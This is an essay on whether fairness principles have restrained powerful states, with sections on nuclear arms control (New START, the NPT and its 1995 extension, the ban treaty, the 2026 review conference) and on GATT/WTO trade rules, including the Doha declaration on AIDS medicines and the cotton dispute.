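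For three years without inspections, both governments said they were observing equal limits. The US State Department judged in early 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, but it saw no large build-up. This seems to be only limited evidence that limits can hold without inspections, because satellites could still count silos and submarines, and either country could have answered a build-up by loading stored warheads onto its own missiles.

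New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, according to the Associated Press' *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, said the expiry ended an era of "U.S. unilateral restraint". The treaty had restrained Russia equally, so the restraint was unilateral only in comparison with China, which the treaty did not limit. Prothom Alo's *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses* reported Russia's announcement that neither country had any remaining obligations under the treaty.

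China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" because its arsenal was on a different scale. It has at least 600 warheads, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, expects more than 1,000 by 2030. A treaty among three countries would raise the same problem as the battleship ratio. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China more than double its whole stockpile, while limits based on existing strength would fix it in third place, much as the Washington treaty did to Japan. Trump said in November that China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 warheads in exchange for stopping its own build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He called that "a hard thing".

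As of December 2026 no treaty limits the three largest nuclear arsenals, and nobody is negotiating one. On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Its full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), devotes two sentences to nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They agreed to no limits, inspections or timetable. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

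In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), disarmament campaigner Daryl Kimball calls the promise useful but far too weak. The United States, Russia and China have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament. A 2022 statement by all five went further than the promise, naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The one hopeful sign is that Xi's remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

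### Would the limits have held anyway?

Sceptics say that arms agreements last only while they suit the parties. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", because hostile governments can't agree on limits that matter and friendly ones don't need them. He thought it strategically irrelevant whether a treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union evenly balanced, because only the United States wanted to preserve the existing order.

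The record supports much of this. Japan left the naval treaties when it wanted a larger fleet, the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 when it wanted missile defences, and New START ended once the United States had become more worried about China. Even in good years, the agreements often did not limit the most important competition. SIPRI's *Success and Failure in Arms Control Negotiations* (1989) concluded that useful treaties, including the one on intermediate-range missiles, had failed to curb the development of new weapons.

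Gray's formula is too simple, however. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals in 1987, yet the INF Treaty removed more than 2,600 missiles. The sceptical account also does not explain why some agreements lasted so much better than others.

| Agreement | Limits | Means of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Unequal | Notices and outside observation | Capital-ship limits held until 1936 |
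| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Equal | None of any use | Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| SALT I missile freeze, 1972 | Unequal | Satellites | Largely held |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Equal | Satellites | Lasted 30 years, with one major Soviet violation |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Equal | Inspectors until 2001, then satellites | Both destroyed their missiles; United States later accused Russia of cheating |
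| New START, 2010 | Equal | Inspectors until 2020, then satellites | Largely held until it expired |

Compliance is more closely linked to whether it can be checked than to whether the terms are equal. Both unequal agreements largely held, and the worst violation was of an equal agreement that nobody could check. Six agreements are too few to settle the question, particularly because governments tend to choose limits they already know how to monitor.

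Inspection alone does not enforce a treaty. Fred Iklé, who later became a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, wrote that what counts is what happens to the violator after detection. The major violation of the ABM Treaty is a rare case in which a detected violation was reversed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar, after the United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until it did. Susan Koch, another former official on the panel, compared this with violations by Germany after 1919, by Iraq and by North Korea, and found that only the Soviet case ended well. In the other three, the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the enforcers did about stopping it.

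The opposing view is that equal terms made these treaties possible to ratify and easier to keep. CISAC's *Arms Control by Committee*, a summary of a book by a former American arms control lawyer, says a treaty had to satisfy officials in Washington, the allies, the Soviet negotiators and the Senate. Equal numbers were easy to defend to all of them. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, whereas the unequal missile freeze passed only with Jackson's demand attached. But SALT II had equal totals and still stalled, and the Senate approved the battleship treaty almost unanimously even though its terms were unequal, in favour of the United States. Legislators seem to have insisted on equality mainly when their own country would otherwise have had less.

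Equal terms probably helped some treaties last by denying opponents a grievance like Japan's. But fairness did not constrain the governments, since both sides in the nuclear treaties between rivals could refuse anything worse than parity. Developing countries that accepted permanently unequal duties in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had much less power to refuse.

An argument within the American government comes closest of these cases to passing the four-part test. In 1985 Reagan's officials announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed them to test missile defences in space. Reagan wanted the tests, and no Soviet inspector could have stopped them. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and argued that the Senate had approved the treaty on the understanding that it banned such tests. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional reading,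 and the administration kept to that reading. Fear of a Soviet build-up, objections from allies and immature technology also played a part, so the fourth condition remains in doubt. Nunn relied on specific wording and on what officials had told the Senate in 1972 about its meaning, and his case would have been much weaker if he had had only a general promise to deal fairly with the Soviet Union.

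## Did nuclear powers keep their promises to states without the bomb?

The Soviet Union could turn down an unequal missile treaty because it could build more missiles instead. Most countries couldn't threaten to do the same, so they depended on promises from the countries that had nuclear weapons. The United States made the first such promise in 1946, when no other country had the bomb.

### Who disarms first?

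In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an adviser to American presidents, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The authority would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an earlier American draft had left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch insisted on them.

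Governments would first agree on a charter, then the authority would take over the dangerous mines and plants, and inspectors would start work. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over the rest of its knowledge only after this system was operating, with punishments in place. Baruch did not say who would decide that the controls were good enough.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons. They would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. They could discuss international controls after that, and the veto would stay.

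Each side accused the other of asking it to take all the risk. Baruch said that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Both complaints would still have made sense if the countries had swapped positions. If only the Soviet Union had owned bombs, the United States would hardly have opened its mines and laboratories while Soviet leaders decided when to disarm, and the Soviet government would not have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. During the negotiations, in July 1946, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands.

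The Soviet position did soften in public. In October a scientific adviser warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This looks like Elster's civilising force of hypocrisy, except that Stalin's private aim did not change. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. The United States therefore never had to act on its promise to disarm, and nobody can know whether it would have done so.

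### A bargain with a cut-off date

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was meant to keep more countries from acquiring them. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they would have access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI committed every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

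The NPT recognises as a nuclear power only a country that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. A description this narrow defeats role reversal, since no other country could ever fit it. The political scientist Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that unequal rules can still be acceptable if they have a principled basis. In the NPT that basis was the bargain itself, which made the inequality look temporary.

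The treaty defined the duties of states without the bomb much more precisely than those of the nuclear powers. Article VI, the disarmament clause, has no deadline, doesn't specify which weapons to cut and puts nobody in charge of checking. Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union kept control of the drafting by submitting identical texts. Other governments pushed for a disarmament clause and got a watered-down one. States without the bomb had to accept inspectors, and the Security Council could act against violators. The five nuclear powers hold vetoes there, and they accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, at a small fraction of their sites.

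The promise of civilian technology has also caused resentment. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, so the United States has pressed some countries not to build one. The United Arab Emirates agreed. South Korean leaders found it deeply unfair that Washington accepted enrichment in Japan and Europe but not in their country. India, which never joined the treaty and built a bomb, obtained a civilian nuclear deal with the United States. Iran, which did join, faced sanctions over its enrichment programme. American officials could answer that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, but the Indian deal rewarded a country for staying outside the treaty.

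The states without nuclear weapons did win one source of leverage. The superpowers had wanted a permanent treaty, but Switzerland, Italy and West Germany opposed this, and the Swiss objected to binding themselves permanently without firm guarantees of disarmament. The compromise was a 25-year treaty, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it.

### The price of permanence

Governments had to make that decision in 1995, at a conference in New York. The United States wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions. Indonesia said this would "ratify inequality in international relations" and preferred renewable periods of 25 years, while Venezuela suggested a single extension of five years. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported at the time that many governments saw the power to renew the treaty as their only leverage over the nuclear powers.

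In January 1995, before the conference opened, the Clinton administration dropped a demand the United States had made in separate talks on banning nuclear tests. It had asked for an easy exit from the ban after ten years, and critics pointed out that this was inconsistent with asking everyone else to renounce nuclear weapons for ever. Arguments from role reversal seldom have so direct an effect in nuclear diplomacy. But the United States also needed votes in New York, so it had a practical reason to drop the demand as well as a principled one.

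It is unclear whether a majority of states supported extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) indefinitely in 1995. Canada collected 103 signatures in favour, more than the 89 needed for a majority, but kept the list private. Two campaign groups that reviewed delegations' statements counted only 63 to 73 in favour and about 92 undecided or supporting something else. These figures come from *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026), an account by one of the South African delegates.

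South Africa, which had built and then dismantled a small nuclear arsenal, supplied the compromise. At a meeting in Pretoria two weeks before the conference, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki decided to back a permanent treaty, but with principles that everyone could use to judge the nuclear powers. Du Preez and a colleague, Peter Goosen, had to draft them overnight. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, used the draft as the basis for talks among about 25 delegations, which revised it through 11 versions.

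The nuclear powers conceded three things in the final package:

- a declaration of principles, which called for a test-ban treaty by 1996, talks on banning the production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons
- more frequent preparatory meetings, and review conferences with a stronger mandate to recommend future steps
- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

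In exchange, the treaty became permanent, and the conference adopted the whole package without a vote.

Albin's case study of the conference, which Tannenwald summarises, found that the deal depended on addressing complaints about fairness. Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Kuwait and Lebanon refused to accept a permanent treaty while Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, stayed outside it. They let the extension pass without a vote only because of the Middle East resolution. Albin also found that disagreement over Article VI was the main reason the conference failed to agree on a review of how well governments had kept the treaty. Complaints about fairness therefore shaped the new promises, but the nuclear powers never accepted a shared judgement of their past conduct.

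Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, attribute the outcome mostly to American power. The United States had moved the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states had missions, and persuaded several Pacific island states to join the treaty in time to vote. President Bill Clinton sent tough messages to Egypt and Mexico, and American officials reminded Mexico of a recent financial rescue. Venezuela's ambassador resigned when his government changed sides, blaming outside pressure. American officials also maintained that the treaty would stay in force even if the conference reached no decision, which left opponents little to gain by holding out. Craig and colleagues see the package as a way for the losers to save face, because nobody could enforce it.

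Du Preez disputes part of this. He found no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind, and says Mbeki regarded freedom from nuclear annihilation as close to a human right. But one delegation's sincerity does not refute the larger argument. The Americans could probably have found a majority, but a permanent treaty narrowly approved over dozens of objections would have been weak. To win consensus, they agreed to principles and meetings but not to a disarmament timetable, which no group of states was strong enough to force on them.

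### What became of the promises

The principles asked the nuclear powers to show the utmost restraint in testing until a ban took effect. The first breach came three days after the conference ended, when China exploded a bomb. A month later France announced a new series of up to eight tests in the Pacific, though it stopped at six after months of protests and consumer boycotts.

Negotiators then finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, on schedule, and all five nuclear powers signed it. This was the most important promise they kept. By then, as Craig and colleagues note, the main nuclear powers had enough data from past explosions to maintain their weapons, so a ban would mostly hold back newcomers. The powers gave up less by signing than they would have in 1970, which makes the treaty a doubtful case under the second condition of the four-part test. It has never entered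 into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

In 2000 a group of middle-sized countries, including South Africa, Ireland and Mexico, won much stronger wording from the nuclear powers, which accepted 13 practical steps and gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. If rhetorical entrapment had worked as it did in the European Union, this public promise would have made it hard for them to retreat. But at the next review conference, in 2005, the United States and others refused to reaffirm the steps. The steps were less precise than the Union's admission rules and included few dates, and the disappointed countries had already made the treaty permanent.

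| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Stronger review process (1995) | More meetings took place, but four of the six conferences since 2000 ended without an agreed outcome |
| Test-ban treaty by 1996 (1995) | Negotiated on time, never in force |
| Ban on producing material for bombs (1995) | No treaty |
| Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (1995) | No such zone |
| Preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (2000) | United States left in 2002 |
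| Eliminate nuclear arsenals (2000) | Deep American and Russian cuts, but no plan for elimination |

Ukraine received a more specific promise. It agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain pledged in Budapest to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, even though the pledge was precise and the breach was obvious without inspectors.

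Some diplomats now wonder whether making the treaty permanent was a mistake, but Du Preez doubts it. If the parties had renewed it for 25 years instead, they would have had to agree on another extension at the 2022 conference, where they could not agree on anything, and the treaty might have lapsed. The states without nuclear weapons did give up leverage by accepting permanence, but they could have used it only by threatening to end a treaty that most of them needed.

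### The duty goes to court

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, answered a question from the General Assembly about whether nuclear weapons were legal. The judges split over using them in extreme self-defence but agreed unanimously that governments had a duty "to pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. On this reading, a government cannot satisfy Article VI by negotiating indefinitely.

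Critics reply that the article mentions only pursuing negotiations, and that the judges themselves added the duty to conclude them. No government can conclude a negotiation alone. The opinion was also advisory, so it bound nobody. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Shared Responsibilities for Nuclear Disarmament* relays the complaint that states can lose their access to nuclear technology if they break their promise not to build weapons, while the nuclear powers face no penalty for neglecting their own promise.

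In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, sought binding rulings against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. The Marshall Islands argued that Britain had broken Article VI of the NPT, and that India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, had broken a similar duty in customary law.

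In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the three governments could not have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing them of a breach. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear-armed states at a conference earlier in 2014, but only in general terms, and Britain did not attend. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss it.

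The Marshall Islands might have fixed that defect by sending Britain a formal complaint and suing again. In February 2017, however, Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, to exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also take part. That July, an American appeals court rejected a separate suit, ruling that judges could not enforce Article VI. A government confident of its good faith could have welcomed a judgement, although it might also have feared that judges would interfere with its defence policy.

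### A ban, and then a deadlock

Other dissatisfied governments stopped waiting for the nuclear powers. Johnson describes how campaigners won bans on landmines and cluster bombs by focusing on what the weapons did to people and negotiating outside forums where a few states could block agreement. They applied the same method to nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part.

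The ban treaty took effect in 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. It forbids every party to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, so it satisfies role reversal far better than the NPT does. But its members had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT or regional treaties, so it requires little new of most of them, and it does not bind the governments whose conduct they want to change. Downs and colleagues would call it shallow for that reason. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons disreputable over time, as earlier bans did with landmines, but few governments thought landmines essential to their survival.

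The NPT still has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). They met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 and failed, for the third conference in a row, to agree on an outcome. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

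Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes a deadlock over one regional issue, which explains why the conference adopted nothing. By then, the text on disarmament already contained very little. The five nuclear powers had worked together to remove commitments to specific action, even as they accused one another of secret tests and reckless build-ups. An early draft called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, but the final one called only for "constructive dialogue". According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the five also removed milder requests for openness about their own weapons.

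The other states kept the draft's support for the test ban, which the United States had tried to delete, and secured a face-to-face discussion of the nuclear powers' reports at the next conference, in 2031. Both were lost with the rest of the draft. BASIC, a British security think tank, says reciprocity has broken down, leaving the treaty legally in force but politically weaker.

Despite this grievance, North Korea is so far the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty. American conservatives conclude that security concerns determine whether governments build bombs, and that talk of unfairness is an excuse. Tannenwald answers that governments not trying to build a bomb regularly make the same complaint. This shows that the complaint is sincere, but it also suggests that those governments would rather have an unfair treaty than none.

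### The nuclear powers' answer

The nuclear powers say they have already disarmed a great deal. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The nuclear powers also point out that Article VI sets no deadline and applies to every party, and they argue that further cuts depend on security conditions. The United States, Britain and France made this argument in 2017, when they said the ban treaty "clearly disregards the realities of the international security environment".

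Some of this is persuasive, since a cut of more than 80 percent is large and no responsible government would disarm without considering what its rivals were doing. But the nuclear powers judge for themselves whether conditions are good enough, and they disagree about who should move next. At the 2026 conference the United States called for talks among all five, and China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

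Complaints about fairness probably account for little of the reduction. The steepest cuts began with the end of the Cold War, several years before the promises of 1995. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. Bush worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the Soviet Union fell apart. George W. Bush's administration later disowned the 13 steps but still cut the American stockpile roughly in half, because it thought the United States had more warheads than it needed.

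New START is better evidence for the other side. Barack Obama's administration believed that visible cuts would give it more influence in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and it signed the treaty less than a month before the 2010 review conference, which agreed on a plan of action. However, the United States and Russia negotiated the treaty's limits, and countries without the bomb had no say in them.

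## Did fairness rules restrain powerful states in trade?

Written rules of fairness should be most likely to restrain powerful governments in trade. Weaker countries have had a formal vote there since the 1940s, and since 1995 they have been able to bring cases against stronger countries before a court-like body. Countries without nuclear weapons, by contrast, never had a vote on how fast the nuclear powers disarmed.

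### Four rules

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) took effect in 1948 with 23 members, 11 of them developing countries. It was what remained of a larger plan for an International Trade Organization, whose charter also had chapters on employment, development and monopolies. American officials expected Congress to reject the charter, so the organisation was never created. Narlikar (2006), in *Fairness in International Trade Negotiations*, argues that this accident shaped what the GATT treated as fair. The rules about process survived, but most of the provisions about who should get what did not.

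The first rule was equal treatment. A government that lowers its tariff on one member's shoes must do the same for every other member. Once foreign shoes cross the border, it may not tax or regulate them more harshly than domestic ones.

Reciprocity required each government to open its own market in return for access to others. Governments had to make matching concessions but could keep unequal tariffs. If India cut a tariff from 60 percent to 40 and the United States cut one from 6 percent to 4, each would have cut its tariff by a third, and they could call the exchange reciprocal even though India's tariff was still ten times as high. Thomas (2008), in *Democratic Governance, Distributive Justice and Development*, points out that the rule fits oddly with the theory behind free trade, which holds that a country gains by lowering its own tariffs whatever others do. Governments that believed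 the theory would not need concessions in return. GATT members nevertheless spoke of reciprocity in almost moral terms.

Each member had one vote, and decisions were supposed to need a majority. In practice members decided by consensus, so a proposal passed if no member present formally objected. Many poor countries had no permanent delegation in Geneva and were not present. Those that were present had to object openly to block a proposal, and some feared that a rich country would punish them for it later. The real bargaining often took place beforehand in invitation-only "Green Room" meetings.

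The last rule gave poorer members easier terms. In 1965 the rich members declared that they did not expect full reciprocity from poorer ones, and from 1971 they could charge lower tariffs on poor countries' goods without lowering them for everyone. But the rule only permitted these lower tariffs, and a rich country could withdraw them at any time. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT in 1995, has 97 provisions of this kind, and Narlikar cites research finding that most of them are not binding.

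### Consensus and power

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2003) argues that consensus often concealed bargaining by power. The GATT's members negotiated in long rounds, each covering many subjects. Steinberg finds that governments opened rounds by following the rules, so every member had to be satisfied with the agenda, but closed them by using power from outside the rules, such as the size of their markets. Bargaining by the rules tends to leave every country better off by roughly similar amounts, while bargaining by power produces lopsided results and may leave some countries worse off. Powerful states therefore prevailed at the most important stage, because binding law emerges only when a round closes.

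Many developing countries disliked the new rules on services and patents in the Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994. Under earlier practice, they could have refused those agreements and kept the market access they already had. The United States and the European Community removed that option. They put nearly all the agreements into a single package that each country had to accept or reject whole. The package included a re-enacted GATT, called "GATT 1994", and the two then withdrew from the original GATT. A country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world. In the end, the developing countries did not object, and nobody outvoted them.

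It is hard to imagine the American government accepting such a choice from someone else, so the tactic fails the role-reversal standard even though the decision followed the consensus rule exactly. Fair procedure was associated with better agreements in 22 trade negotiations, but a procedure can be fair on paper and still leave a weak country no real choice.

Steinberg also argues that strong states kept a rule that seems to favour weak ones because, when any member can object, strong states learn what the others will tolerate. They can then use that knowledge when they write the agenda. Steinberg calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because it preserves the principle that states are equal while letting unequal power decide outcomes. Elster expected hypocrisy to moderate selfish demands, but in this case it mainly made them easier to accept.

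The veto still gave weak countries some leverage when a round was opening, because the United States could not start one without the others. Once there was a package to sign, the United States could threaten to take its market elsewhere. Steinberg's account therefore implies that weak countries would win their best concessions at the start, in the form of declarations rather than binding law.

### Three ideas of a fair deal

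Developing countries have changed what they mean by fairness twice, according to Narlikar, who draws on their speeches, proposals and interviews with their negotiators. Until the mid-1980s they mostly demanded fairer results, which in practice meant selling more freely to rich countries while keeping their own tariffs. An Indian delegate said, "Equality of treatment is equitable only among equals." Developing countries soon had a majority in the GATT but never tried to use it, because rich members might have left to make smaller deals among themselves. They went to the United Nations instead and in 1964 won a new UN body on trade and development. The GATT gave developing countries easier terms in 1965 and 1971, partly in response to this rival.

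Those exceptions made it harder for weaker countries to complain when rich countries also broke the principle of equal treatment, by restricting imports of clothing and farm goods. Elster's consistency constraint worked against the weaker countries because they had asked for exemptions themselves.

In the 1980s, before the Uruguay Round, Brazil and India led a group of ten countries that refused to discuss services, and they failed. Colombia and Switzerland led a mixed group of rich and poor countries, nicknamed the Café au Lait, that was willing to trade concessions. Its draft became the basis for the declaration that launched the round. Another mixed coalition, the Cairns Group of farm exporters, asked the United States and Europe to apply their own free-trade principles to agriculture. This put both on the defensive, which appeals for special treatment had not done.

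Most developing countries concluded that they should accept reciprocity and use the institution's own principles. They agreed to new rules on services, patents and investment, and in return rich countries agreed to bring farming and textiles under the general system. The exchange disappointed them. Rich countries kept their most important textile restrictions until the final stage of a ten-year phase-out, and promised little on farming. Compliance was also expensive. One estimate put Jamaica's cost of adopting a single agreement, on how customs officers value goods, at $840,000.

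From the late 1990s developing countries combined the two ideas. At the WTO's 1999 conference in Seattle, African ministers refused to join a consensus, complaining that the organisers were shutting them out, and the conference collapsed. On substance, developing countries had once asked for exemptions from the rules, but now asked for more time and technical help to follow them. They also tried rhetorical entrapment, saying that they had kept their side of the Uruguay deal and the rich countries had not.

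Some of this was plainly self-interest, but Narlikar finds cases in which larger developing countries supported demands on behalf of the poorest countries while gaining little or nothing themselves. It is less clear whether the arguments worked. Narlikar expected countries that adopted an institution's principles to do better, but calls the evidence inconclusive, because countries that ignored those principles had little success and following them did not guarantee it. In 2006 Narlikar saw promise in the new round of trade talks that governments had launched in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001. They had named it a "development agenda", and its main declaration mentioned "least developed" countries 29 times, though that count reveals little about what any government was prepared to give up.

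### Patents and AIDS medicines

The strongest case that fairness rules restrained powerful states also comes from Doha. The Uruguay package included an intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, that required members to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines. Poorer countries had several extra years to comply. TRIPS also let a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows another manufacturer to make a patented product without the owner's consent, as long as the owner is paid.

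The United States and drug companies opposed governments that tried to use this flexibility. In the late 1990s the United States pressed South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, and 39 drug companies sued to stop it. In early 2001 the United States took Brazil to the WTO over its patent law. AIDS was then killing more than two million Africans a year. Patented drug combinations cost over $10,000 per patient a year in rich countries, while the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350.

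In the spring of 2001 the African members asked the WTO's council on intellectual property to hold a special session on medicines. Brazil, India and others joined them, and the coalition grew to about 60 countries, with help from campaigners such as Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam. The political scientists John Odell and Susan Sell attribute much of its success to reframing. Drug companies had presented patents as property and copying as theft, but the coalition presented the rules as a question of whether sick people could be treated. It asked all members to read the TRIPS agreement in a way that protected public health, rather than seeking an exemption for itself. That made the demand harder to dismiss as special pleading, as Narlikar's account of the Cairns Group would suggest.

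The United States faced its own health emergency in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people. The German company Bayer owned the patent on Cipro, the best-known treatment. Tommy Thompson, the American health secretary, threatened to ask Congress for permission to buy generic copies unless Bayer lowered its price. Bayer cut it from $1.77 to 95 cents a pill. Canada ordered copies from another company but soon settled with Bayer.

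The United States never overrode the patent, but it had threatened to. It had discouraged Brazil and South Africa from using the same threat in emergencies that had killed far more people. Governments rarely face such a direct role reversal, and campaigners made the comparison at once.

American negotiators offered the poorest countries a longer deadline for introducing patents on medicines and offered African countries a pause in complaints against them, which would have left Brazil and India to argue alone, but the coalition stayed together. Its draft said that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" governments from protecting public health, while the United States wanted much weaker wording. The final declaration said the agreement "does not and should not prevent" them from doing so. It confirmed that each government could decide when to issue compulsory licences and what counted as an emergency,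 and it gave the poorest countries until 2016 to introduce patents on medicines.

Three conditions of the four-part test seem reasonably well met. The United States had accepted the flexibilities in TRIPS, its drug industry wanted them read narrowly, and the American government agreed to a broad reading. The fourth condition is doubtful because the coalition also had power. The Seattle conference had failed two years earlier, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the American government badly wanted to launch a new trade round at Doha. Any large group of members could have blocked the launch. But they had that power because of the consensus rule, so a rule of fair procedure let weak countries insist on a fair reading of the law.

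It is also hard to say how much the anthrax letters mattered, because the United States and the drug companies had already begun to retreat. The companies had dropped their South African lawsuit in April, and the United States had withdrawn its complaint against Brazil in June, both under heavy public criticism. The anthrax scare made their old position on drug patents harder to defend.

The declaration mostly confirmed rights governments already had on paper, so Downs and colleagues might call it shallow. It was valuable because it made those rights safer to use. The health researcher Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues later counted 176 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used or considered using such flexibilities, mostly to obtain cheaper medicines.

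Countries with no drug factories gained less. TRIPS required medicine made under a compulsory licence to mainly supply the country that issued it, so a country that could not make its own had nobody to buy from. Ministers at Doha promised a solution by the end of 2002. That December the United States alone blocked a compromise that every other member was ready to accept, because it wanted to restrict the diseases covered. Members agreed on a procedure in August 2003, but it was so cumbersome that in its first twenty years only Rwanda imported medicine under it. The United States also wrote stricter patent rules into trade agreements with individual countries, where it faced no coalition of 60. When Thailand issued compulsory licences for AIDS and heart drugs in 2006 and 2007, the American government moved Thailand to a list of countries whose patent protection it considered seriously inadequate.

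### Cotton and the end of the Doha Round

Thomas counts the decisions on medicines as an important gain for developing countries and contrasts them with the farm talks, which produced no clear reform. Cotton is the clearest example. In 2003 Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali asked rich countries to end their cotton subsidies and to compensate African growers until they did. The United States was paying about 25,000 cotton growers billions of dollars a year, which encouraged them to produce more and pushed down the world price.

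The four governments made their case in the WTO's own terms, saying that they could grow cotton cheaply and wanted only to compete under the rules that rich countries recommended to everyone else. Thomas notes that some developing countries had opened their farm markets further than rich ones had, Mexico through a regional trade agreement and Jamaica on the advice of international lenders. At the WTO's conference in Cancún that September, the draft text offered the four African countries help in moving out of cotton. The conference broke down. In 2005 members promised to cut cotton subsidies faster and more deeply than other farm subsidies, but the promise depended on completing the round, which members never completed.

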